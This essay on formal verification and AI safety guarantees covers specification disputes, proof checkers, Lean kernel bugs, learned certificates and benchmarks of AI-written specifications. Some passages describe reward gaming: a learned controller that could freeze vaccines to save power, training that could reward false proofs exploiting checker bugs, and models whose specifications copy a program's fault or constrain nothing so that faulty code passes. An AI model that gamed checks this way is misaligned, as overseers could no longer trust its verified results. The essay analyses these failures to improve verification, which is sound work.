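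Even if a draft matches the expert's specification, people still have to check whether that specification is right. If it limits only mean kinetic temperature, an equivalent draft allows the same frost. Joshua Turner of the insurer Penn Mutual Life made this point in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a collection of letters to a computing journal. He wrote that a verifier could show only that two encodings of a specification did the same thing, never that either met the intentions of the people who had asked for the system.

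Agreement between two specifications is stronger evidence that they are correct if they have separate origins. Suppose two writers each independently get one specification in ten wrong. Both will be wrong about one time in a hundred, and their specifications will then agree only if they made the same mistake. If one AI model writes both drafts and misreads an ambiguous sentence the same way each time, the error rate among matching drafts may stay close to one in ten.

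### The older argument over "correct" programs

Turner was responding to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, who had argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that program verification was bound to fail. In their account, mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which they explain the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and others restate, generalise and use it. Verifications, they argued, are too long and dull for anyone to read, so they can't go through this process. The three imagined a programmer who gives a verifier a 300-line program, gets back 20,000 lines and the message "VERIFIED", and still doesn't know how reliable the program is. They also thought no program of real size and complexity would ever pass.

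That prediction was wrong. The xv6 proof is about 240 times the length of the kernel, proportionally much longer than the one they imagined, and it passes its checker. People don't have to read it. A defender of verification had suggested this in one of the 1979 letters, pointing out that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either.

Other arguments in the paper have held up better. What people want from a program is informal and the program is formal, so somebody has to take an informal step between them. De Millo and colleagues also say that a match between a program and its specification is valuable only if the two have independent origins, and engineers destroy that independence when they keep adjusting each to fit the other. Real specifications can be enormous. The French national railway's payroll, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. If nobody can read a specification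 that large, the complaint about unread proofs applies to the specification instead, and a small checker doesn't help with that.

The replies disagreed about how much this mattered. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, compared an unverified program to a conjecture, and didn't think a theorem's correctness should be decided by vote. Richard Hill, of the market-research firm A.C. Nielsen, thought that adequate testing could find the serious programming errors, and worried more about errors in specifications because they often forced a rewrite. He cited a survey of 69 organisations that spent 48% of their staff hours on maintenance and enhancement. Only 17% of that time went on emergency fixes and routine debugging, while 60% went on enhancements for users, documentation and efficiency. Those figures show that specifications change a lot, but some of the changes must have been new requests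 rather than corrections. Hill also said that users notice specification errors very quickly, which may be true of payroll, but a nurse who injects a freeze-damaged vaccine may never find out that it was damaged.

The letter with the compiler comparison conceded that people can prove a program meets its specification, but can't prove that the specification is what users wanted. Bugs in verified programs should therefore resemble a trade union's work-to-rule, in which everyone follows the instructions slavishly. For example, a program might send out a cheque for $0.00 because its specification didn't rule that out.

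On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles because its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) sees no reason to think that proving the system correct would have prevented the false alarm. A program and its specification both use the terms of some model, and a proof shows only that they are compatible. If the model leaves out the moon, the program and specification do too. Smith therefore prefers the term "relative consistency" to "correctness". He adds that no theory covers the relation between a model and the world, and that simulations can't test this relation because they also run on the model.

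Smith also shows how hard it is to write down an intention. Suppose a specification says that a program factoring a number C must return A and B with A × B = C. Given 14, the program may return 1 and 14, which meets the specification. If the specification then rules out 1, the program can return −1 and −14. His other example is a rule that a refrigerator must stay between 3 and 6 °C. The rule is too weak, because a refrigerator that flings projectiles when the door opens could satisfy it. It is also too strict, because a working refrigerator could break it if a customer ran a toaster inside.

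Smith accepts that attempting a proof often exposes mistakes, because it forces people to state the model in full. That is also the best argument for auditing W. A written model of the Greenland radar might have included the line "every strong echo comes from an aircraft or a missile", and an astronomer who read it might have pointed out that the moon also returns strong echoes. Smith doubts that anyone would have noticed the problem. Whether an audit would have caught it depends on how well people read lists of assumptions, which experiments could test.

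The philosopher James Fetzer caused a fiercer row in 1988 with *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical machines but is never conclusive, because people learn about machines through experience. In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues protested that he was attacking a parody, since the field's own papers drew the limits of proof carefully. They called his article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had held the view he attacked. He also denied having called verification useless, and said his point was that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee how a program will perform.

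The two sides were closer in substance than their tone suggests. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten, later wrote in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". She also wrote that almost all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan returned to the dispute in *Social processes, program verification and all that* (2009), after large advances in proof assistants. They consider the social side of proof unavoidable and see no conflict between it and formal verification.

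### Objections to guarantees for AI systems

The argument resumed after Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guarantees for AI systems. Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, and that the physical threats people most want to rule out are too complex to model well enough. Supporters of the proposal, including Nora Ammann in a 2025 response to critics, don't claim that a model must match the world in every detail. Cryptographers can prove a protocol secure under stated assumptions without predicting what its users will do, and engineers can show that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. If R requires only that an AI system never send messages outside one channel, W may need to cover little more than some hardware and a network.

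This reply gets weaker as R becomes more ambitious. To predict whether an arbitrary plan will harm anyone, W may have to predict about as well as the AI system that devised the plan. Influence on people is even harder to handle, because someone may want an AI system to change their mind with good arguments but not to manipulate them, and nobody has a formula that separates the two. A rule can limit which channels the system uses to influence people, but it doesn't limit what the system sends through a permitted channel.

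Being cautious about R can make the specification so strict that the AI system isn't allowed to do anything. Some supporters think this is the most likely way for the approach to fail. They propose choosing narrower jobs, such as installing solar panels with robots that don't hurt animals or damage buildings and that speak to people only from a fixed script. Such jobs could be valuable, but a guarantee for the robots doesn't apply to a general-purpose chatbot.

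The objections differ a great deal in how much damage they do:

| Objection | Effect on a guarantee |
|---|---|
| The assumptions contradict each other | Defeats it completely, because the proof covers no history |
| An assumption is false where the system operates | Defeats it there until somebody repairs W and proves the result again |
| Nobody can write an adequate R | Defeats any guarantee of that property, but leaves narrower ones standing |
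| A proof concerns a model and not the world | Limits it to circumstances in which W and S are true, and defeats any claim to certainty |
| Equivalence is undecidable | Leaves it intact, but removes one way to avoid reading the specification |
| Nobody reads the proof | Leaves it intact if the checker is sound |

A guarantee limited to the circumstances that W describes works best when nothing pushes the system out of them, but a capable AI system might. In the bound (1 − ε)^n from Dalrymple and colleagues, the error rate ε also has to hold in whatever states the AI system brings about. Suppose a learned controller can operate the cold store's door and gets rewards for saving electricity. It may learn that on a cold night an open door cools the store without the compressor, and keep the door open for hours, which could freeze the vaccines. An estimate of ε from the months when only staff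 used the door would then be useless.

Engineers can keep the door out of the controller's reach, which makes W easier to defend but limits what the controller can do. They can also monitor the store and switch to a simple thermostat when the readings differ from the model's predictions. That works if the thermostat can still bring the temperature back into range, but it won't restore vaccines that have already frozen.

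## Proof certificates and the programs that check them

People can leave a proof unread only if they trust the program that checks it. George Necula worked out how to arrange this in the 1990s, for operating systems that had to run code from strangers. A digital signature shows who wrote the code, but even trusted authors make mistakes. In Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the author sends a safety proof along with the code:

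1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, which lists the operations that code may perform and the conditions for each.
2. A program called a verification-condition generator goes through the code and produces a formula. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
3. The author proves the formula and attaches the proof.
4. The recipient generates the formula again from the code that arrived, checks the proof against it, and runs the code only if the check succeeds.

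Necula's main example is a short assembly-language function that adds up the integers in a list. If somebody tampers with the code or the proof in transit, the check usually fails, and if it succeeds anyway, the altered code still obeys the policy. But the policy covers only memory access and data types, so a function that returned zero for every list would also pass.

An AI system can replace the author without changing anything for the recipient. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, prove a general version of this for a statistical model that proposes candidates and a checker that tests each one. A candidate that passes is a valid solution, however the model found it. But if no program can decide the whole class of problems, a model that stops after a fixed budget will find no solution to infinitely many problems that have one. So an AI system's failure to prove the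 cold store safe doesn't show that the store is unsafe.

The recipient also has to trust the generator, because a bug in it could make the checker approve a proof of the wrong formula. In a later commercial system, the generator was 23,000 lines of C.

### Solver proofs

Many solvers turn a question into a formula about yes-or-no facts and look for values that make it true. If a solver finds a history in which the cold store overheats, anyone can step through that history to confirm it. If no such history exists, the solver must show in some other way that it covered every case.

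DRAT is a common file format for this. A DRAT proof is a list of "or" statements that ends in a contradiction. Suppose somebody has written four rules for the store:

- The compressor is on or the door is open.
- The compressor is on or the door is shut.
- The compressor is off or the door is open.
- The compressor is off or the door is shut.

A DRAT proof that the four rules cannot all be followed has two lines. The first is "the compressor is on". To check it, the checker assumes that the compressor is off. The top two rules then require the door to be both open and shut, so the compressor must be on. The second line is the contradiction, which follows because the bottom two rules require the door to be both open and shut when the compressor is on.

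DRAT also lets the solver delete statements it no longer needs and add some that don't follow from the formula, as long as adding them can't make a solvable formula unsolvable. The file doesn't record why each added statement is allowed. The checker has to work that out, so checking can take about as long as solving.

Solvers that also reason about numbers need more kinds of proof step. In the LFSC format, a separate file defines the permitted steps, so one small checker can serve several kinds of arithmetic, but people have to trust the definitions. An Alethe proof lists, for each step, the rule applied and the earlier steps used. An Alethe checker needs code for every rule, and for some rules it also has to do a small search.

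Without a proof, people have to trust the whole solver. The company TBTL found a bug in cvc5, a widely used solver, while testing its own verification tool. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how the bug, a misplaced overflow check, could invalidate the verification of cryptographic programs.

A solver proof can be easy for a machine to check but too long for a person to read. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether you can colour every whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, is all one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but not up to 7,825. A colouring of the first 7,824 numbers fits in 978 bytes, at one bit per number, and a program can test it almost instantly. The search that ruled out 7,825 took about two days on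 800 processor cores, and the DRAT proof filled almost 200 terabytes, which would take one person about 190,000 years to read at 2,000 characters a minute.

The team also published a compressed 68-gigabyte certificate, from which anyone can rebuild and check the full proof. People still need to know that the formula expresses the original problem. Luís Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later stated the problem in the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq, proved that the formula encodes it, and built a verified checker for the long proof.

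### Proof terms and kernels

In Lean, the certificate is a term, which is an expression in a small programming language. A proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes a pair of proofs and swaps them. The statement is the term's type, much as "integer" can be the type of a number. Lean's core checker, the kernel, works out the term's type and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement.

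People and AI systems usually write proofs in a richer language than the kernel's. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large algebra collaboration, explains that a program called the elaborator translates these proofs into the kernel's much simpler language. If the elaborator makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result.

Proof checkers can check even very large bodies of work quickly. An export of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, is 5.9 gigabytes and 112 million lines long. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, the official kernel checks it in 33.7 minutes of processor time, and the fastest independent checker takes 63 seconds.

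The kernel can still take too long to check proofs that contain long calculations. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) proves that multiplying two 3x3 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2 takes 23 multiplications. The team used a Lean command that compiles a calculation and accepts the answer without a kernel check. This was 100 to 1,000 times faster, but it meant also trusting two compilers and an arithmetic library. Lean also doesn't check that the compiled program matches the definitions in the statement. When the team compiled a toy program from an out-of-date definition, Lean accepted a proof of "False", from which any statement follows. The team produced a second proof that uses only the kernel.

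### Invariants and barrier functions

An inductive invariant, such as the cold store's interval, is usually much shorter than a solver proof or a Lean term. A barrier function describes the same kind of set with a number. It is at most 0 for every starting state and above 0 for every unsafe state, and no step leads from a state at or below 0 to one above it. For the cold store,

B(T) = |T − 4.95| − 1.2

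is at most 0 exactly when T lies between 3.75 and 6.15 °C. Its values at 2 and 8 °C give the store's margin on each side.

The certificate fits on one line, but the checker has to confirm the condition on steps for infinitely many states. In the cold store example, this takes four lines of arithmetic. If the next state depends on a neural network, the checker may need a solver, so checking also requires a search. A cautious engineer could require the solver to produce its own proof, which a simpler program could check.

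### Bounding a probability

The cold-store model puts a hard limit on the disturbance. When a model gives probabilities instead, an unsafe state may always be possible, and the certificate has to bound how likely it is. One way uses a function V of the state with these properties:

- V is never negative.
- From any safe state, V one step later is on average no higher than it is now.
- V is at least 1 on every unsafe state.

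The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most V at the start. To see why, stop each history as soon as it reaches an unsafe state, and let Vₙ be the value of V after n steps. Since V doesn't rise on average in any one step, it doesn't rise on average over n steps:

average of Vₙ ≤ V(start).

Vₙ is at least 1 in the histories that have reached an unsafe state and at least 0 in the others. Its average is therefore at least the probability of an unsafe state within n steps:

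P(unsafe within n steps) ≤ average of Vₙ ≤ V(start).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on n, so the bound holds for all time. If V is 0.01 at the start, the risk is at most 1%. Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale, and the inequality goes back to Jean Ville in the 1930s.

Suppose a power cut has left the cold store at 7 °C. In a crude model, the store cools by one degree each minute with probability 10/11 and warms by one degree with probability 1/11. The emergency ends at 5 °C, and 9 °C is unsafe. Let V(T) = 10^(T−9), which is 1 at 9 °C and 0.01 at 7 °C. Starting from 7 °C, the average of V a minute later is

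10/11 × 0.001 + 1/11 × 0.1 = 0.01,

so V has not risen. The same sum works at 6 and 8 °C, which means the risk is at most 1%. The exact risk in this model is 0.99%.

The bound is only as good as the model's probabilities. If the store really warms with probability 1/5, the risk is 5.9%.

A bound that holds for all time is suitable for an emergency that ends. But a store that faces the same small risk every day will eventually fail, so no V can give it a low bound for all time. Engineers can instead let V rise by an average of up to c per step. By the same argument, the risk over n steps is then at most V(start) + cn. If each step is one minute, V starts at 0.001 and c is one in 100 million, the risk over a year is at most 0.63%.

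### Certificates that neural networks learn

Finding a suitable V by hand is hard for complicated systems, so researchers train neural networks to represent one. Much of this work concerns Lyapunov functions, which show that a system settles at a chosen resting state. A Lyapunov function is zero at the resting state, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system runs, much as a ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction until it stops at the bottom.

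Training can enforce these conditions only at sampled states. Researchers therefore alternate between a learner and a solver in a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). The learner trains V on the samples, and the solver searches the whole region for a state that breaks a condition. Any such state is added to the training data, and the learner retrains V. The loop stops when the solver proves that no violating state exists.

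In the power-cut example, a learner aiming for a lower risk might propose V(T) = 100^(T−9), which would bound the risk at 0.01%. A solver could reject it by returning 8 °C as a counterexample, where V rises from 0.01 to an average of about 0.09 a minute later. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls it unintuitive to pair an imprecise learner with a formal verifier, but reports that the pairing works on many different problems.

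*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the solver's part by using networks whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the state space into regions and is linear within each one. A linear function on a bounded region has its lowest value at a corner, so the solver can test whether V is positive by evaluating it only at the corners. To test whether V falls, the solver bounds the system's motion separately in each region.

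The worked example is a system with two variables and no polynomial Lyapunov function. A candidate network with eight neurons divided the state space into 16 regions and failed in ten of them, and the solver returned a counterexample for each. On larger networks, Hyperlyve lists the regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools. It has also proved stability for systems that the best existing verifiers can't handle.

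Other solvers bound a condition over a whole region, and split the region if the bound is inconclusive. Suppose the condition is x² − x + 1 > 0 for x between 0 and 1. Bounding x² and x separately gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 + 1 = 0, which is inconclusive. After a split at 0.5, the same method gives at least 0.5 on the lower half and at least 0.25 on the upper half, which proves the condition.

α,β-CROWN, the program that Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, uses sharper bounds and handles tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. The number of variables is still a problem. Cutting each variable's range into 100 parts gives 10,000 pieces for two variables and a trillion for six. α,β-CROWN splits only where it has to, so it can often manage with far fewer, but Yarbrough and colleagues blame the method's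 cost for its trouble with complex systems of many variables.

Training has also become more elaborate. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) applies the loop to vehicle platoons, drone formations and small power grids. It starts from 30,000 pairs of states and allows up to 100 rounds. It adds each counterexample to the data with 20 slightly altered copies, so that the learner also corrects the area around that point. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses violations found by quicker, informal searches as well as those the solver finds.

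Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking their kind of Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. A single violating state quickly refutes a candidate, but most computer scientists would expect that no method can quickly confirm every valid one. This is awkward for ARIA's description of certificates as "efficiently checkable arguments". The trained network may be a small file, but the evidence that it is valid includes all the solver's work. A solver could save its pieces and bounds for a simpler program to recheck, but the saved file might be enormous.

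### Bugs in the checkers

A soundness bug in a kernel lets somebody prove a false statement. According to *Lean4Lean*, which describes an independent checker for Lean, nobody reported such a bug in the Lean 3 kernel over its whole release history. Lean 4's developers then extended the kernel for speed, with features such as fast arithmetic on large numbers and nested data types, and introduced some soundness bugs in the process.

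In 2026 AI systems helped people find several more bugs in proof checkers. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. According to the developers' postmortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a nested data type, and the proof put an expression there that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's bug had been public for about a week, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after the report.

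Lean's developers (2026) warned that this bug worked even against comparator, the tool they recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs. They had fixed a different bug six days earlier and credited Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol in their notice (2026). The August patch (2026) closed three more routes to a proof of False, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models.

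| Fixed in 2026 | Fault | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A hidden definition could mention a variable that nothing defined | Comparator was unaffected |
| 28 July | The kernel left part of a nested data type unchecked | Nanoda didn't share the bug, but lean4lean did |
| 21 August | Whether two expressions counted as equal depended on earlier comparisons | Nanoda rejected both known exploits |
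| 21 August | The kernel let some proofs pass as data | Nanoda accepted the false proof, but lean4lean probably wouldn't have |
| 21 August | A counter overflowed and corrupted memory on machines with at least 18 GB free | Checkers that don't run on Lean's own runtime were unaffected |

Lean's developers point out that the three August bugs can be triggered only by deliberately constructed input, so they matter only for proofs from untrusted sources. AI-written proofs are one such source. Training that rewards a model for every proof a checker accepts may also reward false proofs that exploit a bug.

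People have also found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, according to *Why is it all in the kernel?* on the blog Machine Logic.

Running a second checker helps if it has different bugs from the first. In late November 2026, Lean Kernel Arena was testing 36 checkers and variants on 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs. Fifteen of the 36 rejected every invalid proof. But six accepted the same invalid proof, and some of those six were versions of one another. Lean4lean had the July bug because its developers had copied the official kernel's handling of data types. An auditor should choose checkers with separate origins and keep all of them up to date.

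Faults outside the kernel can also mislead people. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean marking a nonsensical proof as correct. The security firm was using GPT-5.6 to review code when it found the fault, which was in the function that cuts up text.

### Axioms, rounding and the installed system

A proof can also pass because somebody added an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, including the marker for unfinished proofs. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a large formalisation project in quantum computing that compared this list with the expected one at every build. On 20 May 2026 a theorem came to depend on an unfinished lemma, and the expected lists no longer contained only Lean's standard axioms. An audit caught the change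 14 minutes later.

An axiom list doesn't reveal assumptions written into the theorem itself, so the project used other checks and human review for those. It also doesn't reveal kernel bugs. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-72844*, a security notice about the nested-data bug, reports that the resulting proof of False carries no axioms.

Learned certificates are also vulnerable to rounding errors. Their conditions concern real numbers, but computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. In the usual 64-bit format, 10^16 + 1 is rounded to 10^16, so a checker that ignores rounding would miss a rise in V from 10^16 to 10^16 + 1. A checker can avoid such errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the true value always lies between them. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that many neural-network verifiers didn't model rounding accurately, and that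 people could systematically find inputs for which a verifier's result was wrong.

Exact arithmetic also depends on software. The August patch made Lean require a newer version of its large-number library because older versions could give wrong answers in rare cases.

Checkers also use tolerances near the resting state, where V barely changes. Sample code from Li and colleagues checks that V one step later is below 0.9V + 0.000001. Passing this check shows that V falls to about 0.00001, but not that it reaches zero. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* handles the area around the resting state with a separate algebraic argument.

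The certificate applies only to the version the checker examined. Suppose engineers verify a controller with 32-bit numbers, then round them to 8 bits to fit a cheaper chip. The chip runs a different network, so somebody has to check V again. Engineers can catch such a swap by comparing the cryptographic fingerprints of the installed and verified files. Proof-carrying code avoids the problem for programs because the recipient generates the formula from the code it is about to run.

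Engineers can verify the checker as well. The CakeML project builds proof checkers and proves them correct down to the machine code. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* lists what people still have to trust: the definitions of the input format and the logic, the model of the processor and its memory, and the proof assistant that checked the checker. Even with a fingerprint and a verified checker, engineers working on a cold store would still have to test the chip's arithmetic, because if the chip rounds differently from the model, the compressor may switch at a slightly different temperature from the one in the proof.

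## Tests of AI systems that write specifications

Researchers need more than proof checking to score AI-written specifications. Experts read slowly and make mistakes, so most tests use short programs and score the specifications automatically. Each program's specification is a contract. Its precondition states what the program may assume about the input, and its postcondition states what must be true of the output.

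Most automatic scores use one or more of these checks:

- The specification compiles.
- A verifier proves that a given program meets it.
- It accepts the correct outputs in a set of test cases.
- It rejects wrong outputs, which researchers often make by altering correct ones.
- A proof shows that it is equivalent to a reference specification, usually written by an expert.

Testing a specification on correct outputs can show that it is too strict, and testing it on altered outputs can show that it is too weak. A proof that it is equivalent to a reference covers every input, but the specification will then share any mistake in the reference.

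### Elements that two lists have in common

Lahiri's example of finding the elements two lists have in common shows why altered outputs are useful. GPT-4 wrote the specification, and experts wrongly labelled it "strong". It requires every element of the result to be in both lists and allows no duplicates.

Take the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], for which the correct result is [2, 3]. The specification compiles and accepts this result. But it says that x is in the result *only if* x is in both lists, when the writer should have said *if and only if*. The difference shows up when something is missing:

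| Result | With "only if" | With "if and only if" |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] | accepted | accepted |
| [2, 7, 3] | rejected | rejected |
| [2] | accepted | rejected |
| [] | accepted | rejected |

In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024), each problem has three test cases, and a program alters each correct output in up to five ways. For a list of integers, it drops an element or inserts a random number. Only dropping an element exposes the flaw in this example. Lahiri reports that across the whole evaluation, automatic scoring revealed three wrongly labelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that the human labellers had missed.

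The score is the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects. It allows for altered outputs that are still right, such as [3, 2] instead of [2, 3] when order doesn't matter. Testers can also alter the program instead of its output. *MutDafny* (Amaral and Mendes, 2025) used this method to identify five weak specifications in a dataset of 794 programs.

### When the program may be faulty

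Many tests of AI-written specifications use only correct programs and count every pass as a success, even though people usually verify a program because they don't know whether it is correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, also used faulty programs. For 500 programming-contest problems, they collected 1,403 human-written C solutions, including 500 correct ones and 903 that gave wrong answers. The solutions average 33 lines.

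GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro each wrote a specification after reading a problem and one solution, with no hint of whether the solution was correct. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that the solution met the specification. If the specification matches the problem, a correct solution should pass and a faulty one should fail.

A faulty solution can also fail for a bad reason, such as a specification that asks for something else entirely. Wang and colleagues therefore ran each faulty solution on up to 40 test inputs and recorded which runs broke the specification. They sorted the specifications into these classes:

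- **Correct:** the faulty solution fails, and the specification matches the problem.
- **Wrong:** the faulty solution fails, but the specification doesn't match the problem.
- **Misled:** the faulty solution passes because the specification describes what the solution does instead of what the problem asks for.
- **Weak:** the faulty solution passes because the specification is too weak to rule out the fault.

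| Specifications for the 903 faulty solutions | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 222 (25%) | 219 (24%) | 235 (26%) |
| Wrong | 103 (11%) | 109 (12%) | 156 (17%) |
| Misled | 48 (5%) | 36 (4%) | 27 (3%) |
| Weak | 35 (4%) | 33 (4%) | 6 (1%) |
| Compiled, but unclassified | 82 (9%) | 116 (13%) | 303 (34%) |
| Didn't compile | 413 (46%) | 390 (43%) | 176 (19%) |

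Only about a quarter of the faulty solutions received a specification that demonstrably exposed the fault for the right reason. Misled specifications outnumber weak ones for every model, and also in a sample of 150 that people classified by hand (48 misled, 27 weak).

Faulty solutions passed in at most 9% of cases, but few correct solutions passed either. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, 73 correct and 83 faulty solutions passed. More than half of the passing solutions were therefore faulty, compared with 64% of all solutions in the benchmark, so a pass was only weak evidence that a solution was correct. GPT-5.5 did better, with 126 correct and 33 faulty solutions passing, but one in five passing solutions was still faulty.

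A failure can be just as uninformative. For solutions with nested loops, GPT-5.5's compiled specifications failed in all 207 cases where the solution was faulty and in 107 of the 112 cases where it was correct.

A model can even get a higher pass rate by ignoring the problem. On correct solutions, the three models' specifications passed 341 times out of 1,500 when the models had only the code, and 277 times when they also had the problem. In one problem, the task is to count the cells in a diamond that grows by a layer at a time, and a correct solution returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 had only the code, it copied this formula into the postcondition and the solution passed. When it also had the problem, it defined the number layer by layer, as in the problem. The solution then failed because Frama-C's solvers didn't manage the induction needed to prove that the definition and the formula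 agree. If the programmer had mistakenly written 2n(n + 1) + 1, a specification that copied the mistake would also have passed.

Wang and colleagues also let the models revise their specifications using the verifier's messages, with an AI judge deciding when to stop. Revision, together with a separate first step for reasoning about the problem, raised the number of correct solutions that passed from 277 to 364. The number of correct specifications for faulty solutions rose from 676 to 799 out of 2,709, but GPT-5.5's count peaked after the first revision and then fell. An error message shows that the program and specification disagree, but not which one to change.

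The models were better at judging whether a program was correct without formal specifications. HoarePrompt, an existing method, has a model describe in ordinary language what is true at each point in a program and then give a verdict. With GPT-5.5, it accepted 87.5% of correct solutions and 6.4% of faulty ones in a subset of 557. Verification against GPT-5.5's specifications accepted 25% of correct solutions and 4% of faulty ones in the full set. HoarePrompt's verdicts include no proof, but they would be far more useful for separating correct programs from faulty ones.

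The models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, so they can probably do better than this. But a specification can still copy a program's fault when that reasoning is switched on.

### Specifications that pass but constrain very little

To examine which specifications can count toward a high pass rate, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, gathered 14,936 verifier-accepted specifications of Java methods, most of them from AI models. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and more than half of that group had no specification at all, only the original code. In another 5.6%, the model had changed the code.

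Spec-Harness computes four scores. Two test whether the postcondition accepts correct outputs and rejects altered ones. The other two test whether the precondition admits inputs that the method handles and excludes inputs on which it fails. To test an output, Spec-Harness replaces the method's body with a fixed input and output, then uses the verifier to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects the pair. If the verifier can prove neither, the pair doesn't count.

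Only 35.6% of the accepted specifications scored at least 75% on both postcondition tests. One that missed this threshold was for a method that swaps uppercase and lowercase letters and leaves other characters unchanged. Its postcondition required a lowercase letter to become an uppercase letter, but not the same letter, so turning "q" into "A" would satisfy it. Its precondition excluded characters such as "+", so the specification did not require the method to leave them unchanged.

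Houdini, an older tool that doesn't use AI, had the highest pass rate, 94% on a set of 120 methods, but only 2% of the methods got a specification that did well on both postcondition tests. Houdini proposes conditions from templates and removes those that the verifier refutes. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory preconditions accumulate. In 91% of Houdini's accepted specifications with a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input, which made the specification vacuous.

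The gap also appears with a recent model. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running gpt-6.1-sol, wrote specifications for 120 methods from a harder benchmark. The verifier accepted 74% of them, but only 25% were accepted and also did well on both postcondition tests. When Codex had access to the Spec-Harness scores while it worked, this share rose to 41%, measured on test cases it hadn't seen. Anthropic's Claude Code improved less, from 23% to 28%, and the share the verifier accepted fell from 68% to 45% because stronger postconditions are harder to prove.

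These scores are approximate. Two doctoral students rated 100 specifications by hand, and the combined postcondition score matched their verdict on 67 of them. Spec-Harness also treats the method's actual behaviour as correct, so a specification that perfectly describes a faulty method's behaviour gets full marks.

### Good specifications that fail

Pass rates can also make specifications look worse than they are. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models on 303 C functions. VeriFast, a verifier for programs that manage their own memory, needs both a contract and many hints about which parts of memory the program is using at each point, so a correct contract can fail for lack of hints. For a function that adds an item to the end of a list, the specifications and hints take 34 lines and the code takes 16.

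Only 31.4% of the functions passed verification, but the researchers judged that 92% of the contracts kept or strengthened the intended behaviour. In a sample of failing functions, 94% of the 1,652 errors came from problems such as VeriFast's syntax or a missing hint, and 6% were logic errors.

When the models started from a formal contract, 97% of the results kept or strengthened it, but when they started from an English description of the intended behaviour, only 83% did. English descriptions led to 114 of the 116 weakened contracts. The researchers disagreed more than 275 times when they judged the 909 results that came from English, because the descriptions were ambiguous.

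In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the difficulty of proof from affecting the score. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. For each test case, an AI prover had to show in Rocq that the specification accepts the correct output, which is much easier than proving something about all inputs. Each exercise had about 756 correct outputs and ten wrong ones. A specification succeeded if the prover proved that it accepts every correct output and couldn't prove that it accepts any of the wrong ones.

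The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28% of the exercises. But the same prover succeeded on all the correct outputs for only 30% when it used specifications that experts had written and reviewed. The model's score was therefore close to the highest possible with this prover, and it reflects the prover's limits at least as much as the quality of the specifications.

The wrong outputs didn't eliminate any of the six models' specifications. Yang and colleagues conclude that specifications that accept every correct output are usually precise enough. The test may also have been too easy to pass, because the prover attempted a proof only if an AI model first judged that the specification accepted the wrong output.

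### CLEVER and VERINA

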